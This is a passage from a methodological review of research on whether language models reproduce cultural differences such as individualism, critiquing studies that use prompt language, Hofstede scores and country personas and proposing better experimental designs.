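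Sun and Wang's criticism of the original study is good. The study by Lu and colleagues had 21 statements across the three rating scales, 12 stories about behaviour, and only four items each for logic and change. Running four items 100 times doesn't turn them into 400 items. If one of the four reads a little differently in Chinese, every run will repeat the distortion, and it will show up in the statistics as a highly reliable cultural difference. Lu and colleagues also didn't release their items or prompts, so Sun and Wang had to write their own.

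Some of the new items test something other than what they were meant to test. The first experiment was supposed to replace the three collectivism scales, but its sample item is a question about how likely the relationship between two people in conflict is to improve. An answer could reflect optimism or a belief that people change, but it has little to do with whether someone puts the group first. Adding a reminder that people often grow and change had a very large effect (d = 2.1), so the wording evidently affected the models' answers, but the question was still not about collectivism.

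In the second experiment, the prompts asked the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both English and Chinese. Lu and colleagues had already found that this kind of instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so switching to Chinese may have no further effect.

The instructions may also have suppressed an effect. The sample prompt instructs models not to make assumptions about unstated details, such as cultural background, and to choose the neutral rating when a scenario lacks detail. Sun and Wang required a justification of 20 to 50 words that refers to the scenario, which may have pushed the models further towards the literal text. Each answer also had to be a single number, which rules out the ranges and "it depends" answers that Lu and colleagues found were more common with Chinese prompts.

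Temperature can't explain the disagreement, because Sun and Wang list it as 0 for both studies. The newer models might explain it, since GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5 are successors of the models that Lu and colleagues used, and their developers may have trained them in ways that make answers more alike across languages. Separating this effect from that of the changed questions would require giving the old questions to the new models.

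The logic experiment is harder to interpret. Sun and Wang describe using arguments that agree or disagree with collectivist values, but their results compare accuracy on factual questions with accuracy on reasoning. The answers hardly depended on language in either case, but it isn't clear which hypothesis this finding counts against.

Sun and Wang repeated the circles task with the original picture and four items, and only ERNIE's choices changed with the language. GPT's did not, although GPT had shown the effect in the earlier study. Sun and Wang acknowledge that four items are too few for a statistical test. But this is the only comparison in which both teams used nearly the same measure of the self, and the results support the sceptics for every model except ERNIE.

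The individual models' ratings also show some effect of language. Seven of the roughly thirty comparisons between languages were significant, when chance alone would produce one or two. The largest difference was in the second experiment, where Qwen's ratings rose by more than half a point on a seven-point scale when the prompt was in Chinese. In the fourth, GPT's ratings rose by 0.23 in Chinese while Kimi's fell by 0.30. The average over all eight models is close to zero partly because such shifts cancel out.

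### Two models that react in opposite ways

Hu and colleagues designed their study to separate the effect of a model's origin from the effect of the prompt's language. For the text tasks, they tested GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 in English and Chinese. None of their eight tasks measures self-concept, so the study provides only indirect evidence about it.

In the most relevant task, the models rated ten possible reasons why one member of a team working on an important project is always late. Some reasons blamed the individual and others blamed the group. In Chinese, ratings for the group explanations rose from 2.93 to 3.05, and ratings for the individual explanations fell from 4.74 to 4.68. Both changes are tiny, but they are in the direction that Lu and colleagues would predict. The drop in ratings for the individual explanations came from ERNIE, as GPT-4o's ratings of them didn't change significantly.

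Another task was to choose which two of three things go together, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog. Pairing the seagull with the sky is the relational choice, which is more common among East Asians. Atari and colleagues had used a similar task in English and found that GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

Hu and colleagues report that language made no difference to the overall score on this task, but they give ERNIE's scores separately. GPT-4o's scores in the table below are calculated from ERNIE's scores and the overall averages. Higher scores mean more relational pairs.

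| | English prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.30 | 8.90 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 6.78 | 5.30 |
| Average | 7.04 | 7.10 |

Language had a large effect on both models, but in opposite directions. In Chinese, GPT-4o became more "East Asian", as Lu and colleagues would expect, and ERNIE became less so. The average is flat because these two effects cancel out. A study of GPT-4o alone would have supported the idea that Chinese prompts bring out a Chinese style of thinking, and a study of ERNIE alone would have refuted it.

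A model's country of origin did not predict its answers any better. GPT-4o made more relational pairs than ERNIE in both languages, the reverse of the difference between Americans and Chinese people. ERNIE rated the group explanations for the colleague's lateness higher than GPT-4o did, as a Chinese person might, but it also rated the individual explanations higher, so it seems to have given higher ratings in general.

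Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern with emotions. Americans tend to want excitement more than Chinese people do, and Chinese people tend to want calm more than Americans do. English prompts raised the models' ratings of both, which showed that English made the ratings more positive. If the researchers had asked only about excitement, English would have seemed to make the models answer more like Americans. In studies of self-concept, researchers should likewise check whether a model that agrees more with collectivist statements in Chinese also agrees more with individualist ones.

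Hu and colleagues offer two explanations for these irregular results. Models learn from overlapping web text, wherever their developers are, and later training from human feedback pushes them all towards the manner of a cheerful assistant. Hu and colleagues also cite interpretability research suggesting that models represent a concept in largely the same way in every language. Shared concepts would explain why language often has little effect, but not why it had a large effect on the seagull task, in opposite directions for different models. Each prompt had only one wording, so an oddity of translation could be involved.

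### Can language stand in for a cultural score?

A direct comparison of individualism in English and Chinese also shows small, uneven differences. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) scores four models on Hofstede's dimensions. The individualism score was lower in Chinese than in English for GPT (0.12 against 0.15), Llama (0.25 against 0.35) and DeepSeek (0.13 against 0.19), but higher for Qwen (0.13 against 0.04). Scores varied more by model than by language, and Llama scored higher in Chinese than any of the other three did in English.

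The language of a prompt sometimes changes a model's answers, and for some models and tasks the change looks like a cultural difference between people. Lu and colleagues probably found a real pattern in GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5. But prompt language doesn't affect every model in the same way, so it can't serve as a cultural score, which has to mean the same thing across models.

Even if prompt language had a strong and steady effect, it wouldn't be a good substitute for IDV, because countries that share a language can have very different scores. For example, Wedgwood and colleagues used English for both Britain and Kenya, and Spanish for both Colombia and Argentina. Britain scores 89 on Hofstede's original list, while East Africa, the region that includes Kenya, scores 27. Colombia scores 13 and Argentina 46.

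Comparing only English and Chinese also can't isolate the effect of individualism, because the two languages differ in grammar and in the amount of text online. To link language to IDV, researchers would need perhaps twenty languages whose speakers differ in individualism, including some whose speakers are wealthy but score low on individualism, or the reverse.

Language and country can have opposite effects. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, ChatGPT-4o rated how depressed a person in a short description was. The average rating was lower when the key message was in Chinese than when it was in English (66.7 against 68.2), but higher when the description featured people living in China than when it featured people living in the United States (68.6 against 66.3). A researcher who had used the Chinese language to represent China would therefore have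 got the direction of the difference wrong. The study assigned a country to the people described, not to a persona, so this isn't quite the same as asking the model to answer as a Chinese person.

A safer approach is to name the country and treat language as a possible source of error, either by using the same language for every country or by varying it independently of country. Using English throughout, as Luo and colleagues did, makes the personas comparable, but it may also make them all a little more like people in English-language text.

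None of the three studies of Chinese and English asked for "I am" statements, and translating the test could bias its results. The usual Chinese equivalent of "I am", *wǒ shì*, goes naturally with nouns, as in "I am a teacher" or "I am a daughter". Chinese speakers would normally use a different construction to say "I am honest". A model that completes *wǒ shì* ten times might list more roles because the grammar calls for nouns, and a coder would count those roles as evidence of an interdependent self. Asking "Who am I?" and leaving the form of the answer open would reduce this problem in both languages.

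## Simulated people given Hofstede scores as numbers

A researcher who can't rely on a prompt's language to convey a culture can instead include the country's individualism score (IDV) in the prompt. The model then has to infer from a phrase such as "44.77 in individualism" how a person with that score would react.

Ni and colleagues used this method to study red tape, meaning rules that take up people's time and effort without achieving anything useful. They tested whether simulated citizens of Germany, Hong Kong and mainland China would respond to it with the same emotions as real people there.

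### From a national score to a simulated citizen

The human data came from laboratory experiments in Germany, Hong Kong and Beijing, with 120 to 150 participants in each. Participants learned that they would get extra money for taking part. Some would receive it straight away, while others would have to wait at least 30 days and fill in their personal details again. Software then inferred their emotions from their facial expressions.

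Ni and colleagues created 200 agents for each region as follows.

1. They took the region's six Hofstede scores from The Culture Factor, whose website they consulted in January 2026. By then it used the revised individualism scores.
2. They drew each agent's own six values from distributions around these scores. They don't report the standard deviation they assumed.
3. They wrote the values into a prompt with the agent's age, sex, job, personality and political opinions. The prompt was in German for Germany, Chinese for mainland China and English for Hong Kong.
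4. They asked the model for a probability for every emotion on a list.

The Beijing prompt describes a 34-year-old software engineer who scores 44.77 on individualism and 90.51 on power distance, Hofstede's measure of how much people accept hierarchy. It defines a larger score as a stronger tendency and instructs the agent to follow his cultural factors. It doesn't give the range of the scale or any other country's score, so it doesn't show whether 44.77 makes the engineer an individualist.

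For comparison, default agents got the scenario in English with no persona at all.

### How the agents reacted to red tape

In the human experiments, the strongest emotions were anger, frustration and confusion in Germany, and fear, surprise and anger in mainland China. Ni and colleagues compared these with each model's three strongest emotions by dividing the number of emotions on both lists by the number on at least one. One match scores 0.2 (1/5), two matches score 0.5 (2/4), and three score 1. Hong Kong has no overlap score because red tape produced no clear emotional pattern there.

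| Overlap with human emotions | Germany, default | Germany, with cultural context | Mainland China, default | Mainland China, with cultural context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

GPT-4o got a perfect score for Germany both with and without cultural context, because its default reaction to red tape already matches the German one. The score is therefore no evidence that the context works.

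With cultural context, all four models appear to have scored below chance for mainland China. Other figures in the paper suggest that the list had eight or nine emotions, and picking three of nine at random would give an average overlap of 0.23, which is higher than any of the four scores. None of the models put fear among the top three emotions, and Gemini scored much higher without the cultural context.

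The human benchmark may be part of the problem. The model predicts what a Beijing student feels, but the benchmark comes from software that classifies the student's facial expression. Where the software detects fear, the student might have called the feeling worry or annoyance. Ni and colleagues treat the facial data as the truth because it is more objective than self-reports, though they accept that the software may work differently across cultures.

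Their other measure is the share of emotions that red tape reliably changed, compared with agents who got the version without it. They publish it as alignment scores, with a different formula for each region, but readers can calculate the shares from those scores.

| Emotions changed by red tape, default → with context | Hong Kong | Mainland China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% → 25% | 25% → 25% | 22% → 22% |
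| GPT-5 | 50% → 12% | 38% → 12% | 56% → 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11% → 0% | 12% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 13% → 25% | 38% → 12% | 33% → 11% |

Among people, red tape had the largest effect in Germany, a moderate one in mainland China and no significant one in Hong Kong. Gemini got the best possible alignment score for Hong Kong only because red tape had no reliable effect on its agents in any of the three places. GPT-4o got a nearly perfect score for mainland China, although its agents reacted about equally in all three.

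Ni and colleagues set the target for mainland China halfway between the default agents' average results for Hong Kong and for Germany, which comes to about 25 per cent. The standard for resembling people in Beijing therefore came from the models' own output, not from human data.

GPT-5's default agents reacted strongly to red tape in every region. Adding cultural context made the two Chinese groups much calmer but left the Germans as upset as before, which is roughly the human pattern. No other model produced it. Ni and colleagues see promise in this result but conclude that such agents aren't ready for use in policymaking.

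### Numbers, biography and language

GPT-5's result may have come from the biography or the language rather than the Hofstede scores. In Hong Kong both kinds of agent worked in English, so language can't explain why the share fell from 50 to 12 per cent there, but the biography still could.

The biographies in the printed prompts could easily produce the whole difference. The Beijing engineer generally supports the government's recent policies and thinks they help social stability. The German engineer values punctuality and insists on clear timetables. A model could use these details, and nothing about individualism, to predict that a delay would annoy the German more.

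The printed Hong Kong prompt has the same six scores as the Beijing one to two decimal places, which separate random draws would almost never produce. The Hong Kong man also has the same job, admires how Beijing ran the Winter Olympics and is applying for a Beijing passport, so he appears to be the Beijing persona with a new place name. The German prompt is also odd, because it describes a German citizen applying for a visa to join his family in Germany.

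These may be only illustrations, since Ni and colleagues report using the extra-money scenario in the experiment. But if the agents in the experiment also had the same scores in both Chinese regions, the scores can't have caused any difference between the regions.

Adding biographical detail can also weaken the effect of nationality. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) compares American and Saudi personas in a system called JEV. Adding gender and age to personas that had only a country reduced its measure of the national difference from 96 to 85 per cent in English and from 81 to 57 per cent in Arabic. Age alone changed the answers about as much as nationality did. The red-tape agents had far more detail, including a marriage, a career and opinions about energy policy, which could have weakened the effect of their Hofstede scores.

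The same study separated two effects of language that the red-tape experiment combined. Translating the survey questions into Arabic reduced the national difference by 29.5 points, while translating the persona description reduced it by only 3.9. The study used only one translation, so its particular wording may explain these results. In the red-tape study, translating the scenario could likewise have changed the emotions even if every agent had the same nationality and scores.

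### What a national mean says about one agent

A national mean can predict the average of a large group of agents, but it predicts any one agent poorly. If 20 per cent of the variation in an attitude lies between countries, as pooled studies of cultural values suggest, the typical error from guessing a person's attitude by their country's mean is √0.8 times the error from guessing the world average for everyone, a reduction of about 11 per cent.

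Drawing a different score for each agent is better than giving all 200 the same one, but the result depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation. Suppose national scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the same 80–20 split applied to personal scores, the standard deviation within a country would be

20 × √(0.8/0.2) = 40 points.

In a country with a mean of 45, more than one agent in five would then fall below 0 or above 100. Hofstede made the scale for national averages, which vary much less than individuals do.

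A standard deviation of 10 would keep nearly everyone on the scale but would make countries far too distinct. If two countries' means were 25 points apart, a random agent from the more individualist country would score higher than a random agent from the other 96% of the time, compared with 67% for a standard deviation of 40. A researcher who chooses 10 because the scores look sensible builds a strong national stereotype into the sample before running the model.

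The model may then exaggerate it further. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated survey respondents with real ones and found that four models treated identity as far more predictive of attitudes than it is among real people. More capable models did no better. On cross-cultural values, the models' predictions for individuals were much less accurate than those of simple methods that use no language model. Telling a model to follow its persona's cultural factors seems likely to worsen the exaggeration, because real people have no such instruction.

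A more flexible approach is to start with national scores and revise them as a person talks. *Don't Box Me In* does this for a model that is trying to understand someone in conversation. The model keeps a short list of countries whose communication style might fit the person, gives each a weight, and averages their Hofstede scores. It then mixes this average with its reading of the person's own style:

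profile = (1 − λ) × weighted national average + λ × the person's own style

For example, weights of 0.6 for the United States (91 on the original list) and 0.4 for Japan (46) give an individualism score of 73. If the person's remarks suggest a score of 30 and λ is 0.5, the score falls to 51.5. The country becomes a starting point that later evidence can override. The weakness is that the same model judges the person's style, and it may rate someone as collectivist just for mentioning their mother.

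### Simulated employees from six nations

Researchers can also use Hofstede scores to change a persona's personality. In *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, Vaid and Whillans simulated 300 employees over six working days. They drew each employee's scores on the Big Five, the standard set of broad personality traits, at random around published human averages. At the end of each day, the model rated the employee's engagement, creativity, trust in the team and psychological safety (confidence that colleagues won't punish someone for speaking up).

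Vaid and Whillans simulated six nations by adding "Hofstede-informed trait offsets", fixed amounts that raise or lower a nation's average personality scores. The study's code is public, but the paper and its appendices don't list the offsets or name the nations. Readers of the paper alone therefore can't tell how large a difference the offsets created between nations, or how much of it came from individualism.

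The differences between the simulated nations matched the directions expected from Hofstede's dimensions in 75 per cent of cases at best. Guessing between two directions would be right half the time. The most consistent effects concerned power distance, not individualism.

Even a higher figure would have meant little, because the test is circular. Vaid and Whillans calculate each employee's usual level of engagement or trust from their personality, using

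b = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + ... + β₅z₅,

where the z's are the five trait scores and the β's come from earlier research on people. Changing a nation's traits therefore changes its employees' usual levels. The standard prompt includes each employee's usual level and typical range, so a model could reproduce much of the national difference by copying a number it has just read. A spreadsheet with the same offsets might have done as well.

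Agreement in direction is also a lenient standard. In the main test, which didn't involve nationality, the models got the direction right for 73 per cent of the links between daily events and employees' states. But the correlations were only around 0.05, compared with 0.20 to 0.70 in published studies of people.

The results for Google's Gemma models suggest that a model can be realistic in one respect while failing in another. The larger model, Gemma-3-27B, came close to the human amount of day-to-day variation but barely distinguished the six nations. The smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, distinguished the nations strongly but had the largest error of any model in the published ranking. Perhaps it relied more on the numbers in the prompt.

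Vaid and Whillans also found that the correlations among the four workplace states were nearly the same in every nation, differing from the overall pattern by 0.014 to 0.038 on average. They regard this as a sign that the simulation holds up across cultures, but a model that ignored nationality would also produce similar correlations in every nation.

A fair test would compare the output with an outside benchmark, such as the trust that real employees in the six nations report. This could show that the offsets are wrong, which is hard to detect by comparing the output with the source of the offsets.

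### Individualism described in words

Before researchers wrote scores into prompts, some described the values in words. Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024), in *I Am Not Them*, gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) a persona that attached "extremely more importance" to either individualism or collectivism, and briefly defined the term. They used the individualist persona in English, French and German and the collectivist one in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The model then rated, from 1 to 9, how much it agreed with eight individualist and nine collectivist statements.

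| Average agreement, without → with persona | Individualist statements | Collectivist statements |
|---|---|---|
| English, individualist persona | 7.00 → 8.49 | 7.37 → 3.41 |
| French, individualist persona | 6.67 → 8.75 | 7.08 → 1.39 |
| Chinese, collectivist persona | 7.66 → 4.15 | 7.54 → 8.57 |
| Japanese, collectivist persona | 7.89 → 4.84 | 7.74 → 8.59 |

Without a persona, GPT-3.5 agreed with nearly every statement, and it agreed with individualist statements more in Japanese than in English. Adding a persona changed its answers greatly. The French individualist persona rejected collectivist statements almost completely. GPT-3.5 answered as if individualism and collectivism were opposites, whereas real Americans score about as high on collectivism as Japanese people do.

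Dong and colleagues interpret this as bias against an out-group, because ChatGPT's agreement with the opposing values fell by an average of 3.96 points across the six languages, while its agreement with its own side's values rose by only 1.15. The rating scale explains much of that gap. The model started at about 7.5 on both kinds of statement, so its ratings could rise by only 1.5 points but fall by 6.5. They rose by about three-quarters of the possible increase and fell by about three-fifths of the possible decrease. In a follow-up, *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) report that the bias against the out-group was about as strong as the favouritism towards the in-group, which fits the rating-scale explanation better.

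Removing the words "individualism" and "collectivism" and keeping only the definitions shrank the drop in agreement with the opposing values from 3.96 to 2.52 points, so the label alone accounted for more than a third of the drop. This matters for simulation because a prompt with "44.77 in individualism" contains the same label. The model may react to the word as much as to the number, and might write a rather individualist persona for someone with a low score.

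These models are long out of date, but researchers still use verbal descriptions. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) converts Hofstede scores into phrases and adds them to prompts that also name the country. Germany becomes "highly individualistic", Japan "moderately individualistic" and China "moderately collective". The phrases are less precise than the scores, but they still indicate which side of the scale a country is on. They also present a disputed score as fact. Japan scores below 50 on Hofstede's original list, so the same method could have described it as "moderately collective".

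### Setting the score against the country

In all these studies, the score or the values came with other information that could have produced the same answers. A country's name has an effect by itself. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) tested six image generators without giving them scores, and adding China to the prompt lowered the individualism of the pictures in all six. So when a prompt includes both "China" and a low score, the score may add nothing.

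The solution is to vary the nationality and the score separately. A researcher could ask in English for ten "I am" statements, with no biography, from four personas: a Guatemalan with Guatemala's original score of 6, an American with the American score of 91, and the same two people with their scores swapped. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

| Share of social self-statements | Score of 6 | Score of 91 |
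|---|---|---|
| Guatemalan | 45% | 36% |
| American | 30% | 20% |

When each has their own country's score, the share is 25 points lower for the American (91) than for the Guatemalan (6). Raising the score from 6 to 91 lowers the share by 9 points for the Guatemalan and 10 for the American. Changing the name from Guatemalan to American lowers it by 15 points at the low score and 16 at the high one. On average, the score therefore accounts for 9.5 points of the difference and the name for 15.5.

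The swapped prompts test whether the model's answers depend on the score or the country. If the Guatemalan with a score of 91 answers just like the American with 91, the model is using the score and the country has no effect. If she answers just like the Guatemalan with 6, the score has no effect. A large difference between the two rows would mean that the model uses the score only for some countries, perhaps because it treats an individualist Guatemalan as implausible.

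A few more prompts would rule out other explanations.

- Leaving out the score, the country or both would give a baseline. A prompt with only a score isn't free of nationality, however, because the model may imagine a country to go with it. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* even asked for this, instructing the model to choose a plausible country for each set of values.
- Using scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 would show whether the answers change steadily or only when the number looks high or low.
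- Replacing "individualism" with an invented word would show how much the label matters.
- Replacing the number with "highly individualist" would show whether models understand words better than scores.

A version with Japan and the United States would need only published scores. The American score is 45 points higher than Japan's on the original list and 2 points lower on the revised one. A researcher could give both personas their old scores and then their new ones. If the model used the scores, the two personas would differ clearly with the old ones and hardly at all with the new ones. If the answers stayed the same, the dispute over which list is right would not matter for this kind of simulation.

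Other researchers have used parts of this design. *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model* (2024) ran the same simulated participants with and without their nationality, changing nothing else. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) varied the persona's nationality, the language and the model's country of origin, and estimated their separate and combined effects. Neither study varied a cultural score, and nobody appears to have run the full experiment with Hofstede's scores.

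The closest attempt trains the model using a different set of national scores. In *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors*, Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026) used the Global Preferences Survey, which scores countries on trust, patience, altruism and three other preferences. They wrote 658 scenarios, each with two possible answers, one showing more of a preference than the other. Training rewarded the more trusting answer for countries with a positive trust score and the less trusting answer for countries with a negative one, regardless of the score's size.

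They trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for each of 16 countries. Each version answered questions from the World Values Survey (WVS), with and without the country's name in the prompt. The distance in the table ranges from 0, when the answers are distributed exactly as in the human survey, to 1.

| Set-up | Correlation with national trust scores | Average distance from human answers |
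|---|---|---|
| Original model, no country named | Not interpreted | 0.462 |
| Original model, country named | −0.07 | 0.369 |
| Trained model, no country named | 0.74 | 0.487 |
| Trained model, country named | 0.67 | 0.401 |

After training on the scores, the model gave answers that followed them but were no closer to those of real people. Naming the country brought answers about 0.09 closer, with or without the training. The original model given only a country's name came closest to real people, but its answers didn't follow the trust scores at all. Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues treat the comparisons with the original model as descriptive, because they couldn't confirm that every run used the same version.

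In the same 16 countries, people's answers to the trust questions didn't closely follow the national trust scores either. The correlation was 0.39, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.79. If a simulation's prompts include IDV, a correlation between its answers and IDV likewise shows only that the model used the score it was given.

Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues didn't pair one country's scores with another country's name, but others could, because the trained models have been released. The United States is positive on all six preferences and Mexico is negative on all six, so the U.S. and Mexican versions had exactly opposite training. Giving the Mexican version a prompt that names the United States would show whether the training or the name influences the answers more.

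## Values, advice and emotions from models told a country

A prompt can also name a country without giving a score. Researchers have done this with value questionnaires, requests for advice and descriptions of emotional events, then checked whether the model answers more like the people who live there. Naming a country usually changes the output. It is harder to tell whether the change brings the output closer to real people's answers, partly because several of these studies have problems with the human data they use for comparison.

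### Six countries on Hofstede's questionnaire

Luther and Brown also gave their eight models Hofstede's 2013 questionnaire with six prompts that each named a country, such as "You are an average person from Japan answering a survey question". Each model answered every question fifty times per prompt, at the highest temperature.

The difference between a persona's individualism score (IDV) and that of the same model's American persona does not depend on the constant that researchers choose for the score. The table gives these differences, calculated from Luther and Brown's published scores.

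| IDV compared with the American persona | France | India | Japan | Iran | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstede's original scores | −20 | −43 | −45 | −50 | −71 |
| GPT-5 | +4 | −79 | −92 | −75 | −89 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −11 | −63 | −55 | −74 | −62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −13 | −50 | −59 | −59 | −59 |
| GPT-4.1 | −4 | −34 | −25 | −42 | −35 |
| GPT-4 | −3 | −38 | −15 | −34 | −29 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0 | −35 | 0 | −35 | −35 |
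| Claude Opus 4 | +30 | −15 | −6 | −15 | −28 |
| Mistral Large | +10 | +14 | +9 | +17 | +3 |
| Average of the models | +2 | −38 | −30 | −40 | −42 |

Seven of the eight models portrayed Indians, Iranians and Chinese people as less individualist than Americans. Mistral Large got the whole order wrong and portrayed Americans as the least individualist of the six nationalities.

The models were much worse at telling apart countries on the same side of the East–West divide. France is 20 points below the United States on Hofstede's index, but the average French persona scored 2 points above the American one. The four Asian countries span 28 points on the index but only 12 in the models' average, mainly because every model except GPT-5 made China too similar to the United States. A model that applied only the rule that the West is individualist and Asia is not would produce roughly this table.

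The models' average gap of 30 points for Japan is smaller than the gap in the original list but larger than the one in the revised list, which is almost zero. GPT-5's gap of 92 points is far too large by the revised list.

In four of the eight models, adding "from the United States" changed the individualism score by less than a point compared with the prompt that named no country. The American personas are therefore weak evidence about whether these models can use a country's name.

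Luther and Brown conclude that individualism matched the human scores better than any of Hofstede's other dimensions. However, some of the low scores may simply come from personas giving all four individualism questions the same rating, which produces a score of 6.95. DeepSeek-V3 got this score for Japan, Iran and China, and Llama 3.1 got it for India, Iran and China, although other combinations of answers can produce it too. All of Llama's individualism scores were either 6.95 or 41.95. Changing one answer by one step accounts for that 35-point difference, so its fifty runs probably gave almost identical answers despite the temperature.

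Naming the country reduced Luther and Brown's own measure, the total distance on all six dimensions, by 22 per cent for India, 19 for Japan, 17 for China and 13 for the United States. It increased the total for Iran by 4 per cent and for France by 14. All eight French personas were closer to the American scores than to the French ones. By model, Llama 3.1 did worst, with a total that grew by 38 per cent. (The published figure of 27 per cent divides by the total after the change instead of the one before it.)

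These distances depend on the constants, so they are less trustworthy than the gaps in the table. Luther and Brown's companion study, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, has the same weakness, but it allows a comparison between naming China in the prompt and asking in Chinese. Across six models, naming China in an English prompt reduced the total distance by 30 per cent. Asking in Chinese without naming the country reduced it by 15 per cent, and doing both reduced it by 22 per cent.

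### Matched Saudi and American personas

*Calibrated to Whom?*, the September 2026 study of Saudi and American personas, uses only differences, so the constants cancel out. It also pairs each of 12 Saudi profiles, such as "a young female from Saudi Arabia", with an American profile of the same age and gender, so neither age nor gender can explain a difference between the countries.

The model, JEV, gives a probability for each possible answer to a fixed-answer question and never writes text. The researchers then average the answers, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if JEV gives answers 1 and 2 a 50 per cent chance each, the persona's answer is 1.5.

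In English, JEV's Saudi personas scored 73.6 points lower on individualism than the American ones. This is close to Hofstede's gap of 66 points (25 against 91). But Almutairi and colleagues scored Saudi Arabia at 48 in 2021, which reduces the gap to 43 points and makes JEV's 70 per cent too large. In Arabic, JEV's gap was 54.1 points, which falls between the two benchmarks.

The study also compares all six dimensions at once. Let **d** be the list of JEV's six Saudi–American differences and **h** the list of Hofstede's. The researchers calculate

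share covered = (**d** · **h**) / |**h**|²

discrepancy = |**d** − **h**| / |**h**|.

The share is how far JEV moved in the right direction, and the discrepancy is how far from the target it ended up. In English the share was 87 per cent and the discrepancy 62 per cent. Both can be high because the discrepancy also includes movement in other directions. For example, someone who sets out for a village ten kilometres to the north, and walks 8.7 kilometres north and 6.1 east, is still 6.2 kilometres from the village.

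JEV differed most from Hofstede on long-term orientation, his measure of whether people put future rewards ahead of tradition. Hofstede scores Saudi Arabia 10 points above the United States, while JEV's Saudi score was 33 points below its American one. JEV's Saudi personas were prouder of their country than its American personas and cared more about doing a service for a friend, and the formula counts both against long-term orientation. A model that had memorized Hofstede's table and worked backwards from it would have got the direction right. JEV seems to have answered from a general picture of Saudis as proud and loyal, which gives the right direction for individualism but not for long-term orientation.

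The same picture may explain why JEV made Saudi women 19 points more individualist than Saudi men. The difference between American women and men was 9 points. The Saudi difference could reflect knowledge or a stereotype, and telling which would require answers from matched Saudi men and women.

The results also depended on how the researchers gave the model its persona. They tried eight ways, including a labelled data field, an ordinary chat prompt that begins "Imagine you are", and a description of a third person followed by a question about which answer that person would choose. The share of the national difference covered ranged from 87 to 107 per cent in English and from 42 to 72 per cent in Arabic. The lowest figure came from the third-person version. In every set-up the Saudi personas remained less individualist than the American ones, so the direction of the difference is reliable.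 Its size varied so much that a researcher who tried only one format could report that JEV captures less than half of the national difference or all of it.

Comparing models' answers with recent survey answers is more informative than comparing them with Hofstede's scores. Wedgwood and colleagues did this using 101 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS) and thirteen countries, including Egypt and Canada. As described earlier, only about a sixth of the shift in GPT-5.4's answers brought them closer to those of people in the named country. This agrees with older research. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* summarises that research as finding that national context shifts models' answers only partly towards a country's.

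### Advice for people in ten countries

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, the independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata tested whether chatbots' advice suits the country of the person asking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each responded to ten dilemmas. In one, a student hates the degree course that their parents went into debt to pay for. In another, a newly married woman's husband expects her to give up her career.

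The dilemmas were written in English or in the user's language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India." Nine countries had three versions each and the United States had one, for a total of 840 responses. Two other language models rated how individualist each response was, from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged the two ratings and compared each average with an anchor, a score on the same scale drawn from one WVS question in the user's country.

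On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the anchor. The published gaps include +1.85 for Nigeria, +0.82 for India and −0.43 for Japan, the only country where the advice was more collectivist than the anchor. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models push Western individualism on users whose societies value family and authority, most of all in Nigeria and India.

The published tables allow a recalculation for all ten countries.

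| | Average advice | Average anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.2 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.9 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.8 |
| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.7 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.6 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.5 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.2 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.4 |

Russia, China and Brazil all have larger gaps than India. But Indian users got by far the least individualist advice, close to the neutral score of 3, so the models adapted most for India. This adaptation doesn't follow Hofstede's original list, where India scores well above China and South Korea on individualism.

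The models' advice was almost equally individualist for China, Mexico and Japan, so the differences between their gaps (+1.2, +0.2 and −0.4) come almost entirely from the anchors. Japan's gap is negative because its anchor is high.

Even with perfect anchors, this design would measure something different from a persona study, because the model advises a Nigerian instead of answering as one. A good adviser in Lagos might not repeat the majority view, particularly to someone who has just explained why they disagree with it. In most of the dilemmas, the user already wants the option that counts as individualist. For example, the student feels "suffocated every day", and a user with severe anxiety wants to see the therapist a doctor has recommended. Telling that user to go ahead is fairly weak evidence of Western values.

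The ratings are also noisy. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.575, which gives their average a reliability of about 0.73 by the standard formula for two raters, 2r/(1 + r). That is acceptable for a country's average but poor for a single response. The judges' prompt also named the user's country, so they might have rated identical advice differently for a Nigerian and an American. The Nigerian and American prompts without a country name happened to be identical, because both were in English. The advice scored 4.17 for Nigeria and 4.23 for the United States, so naming the country doesn't seem to have affected the judges much, at least for Nigeria.

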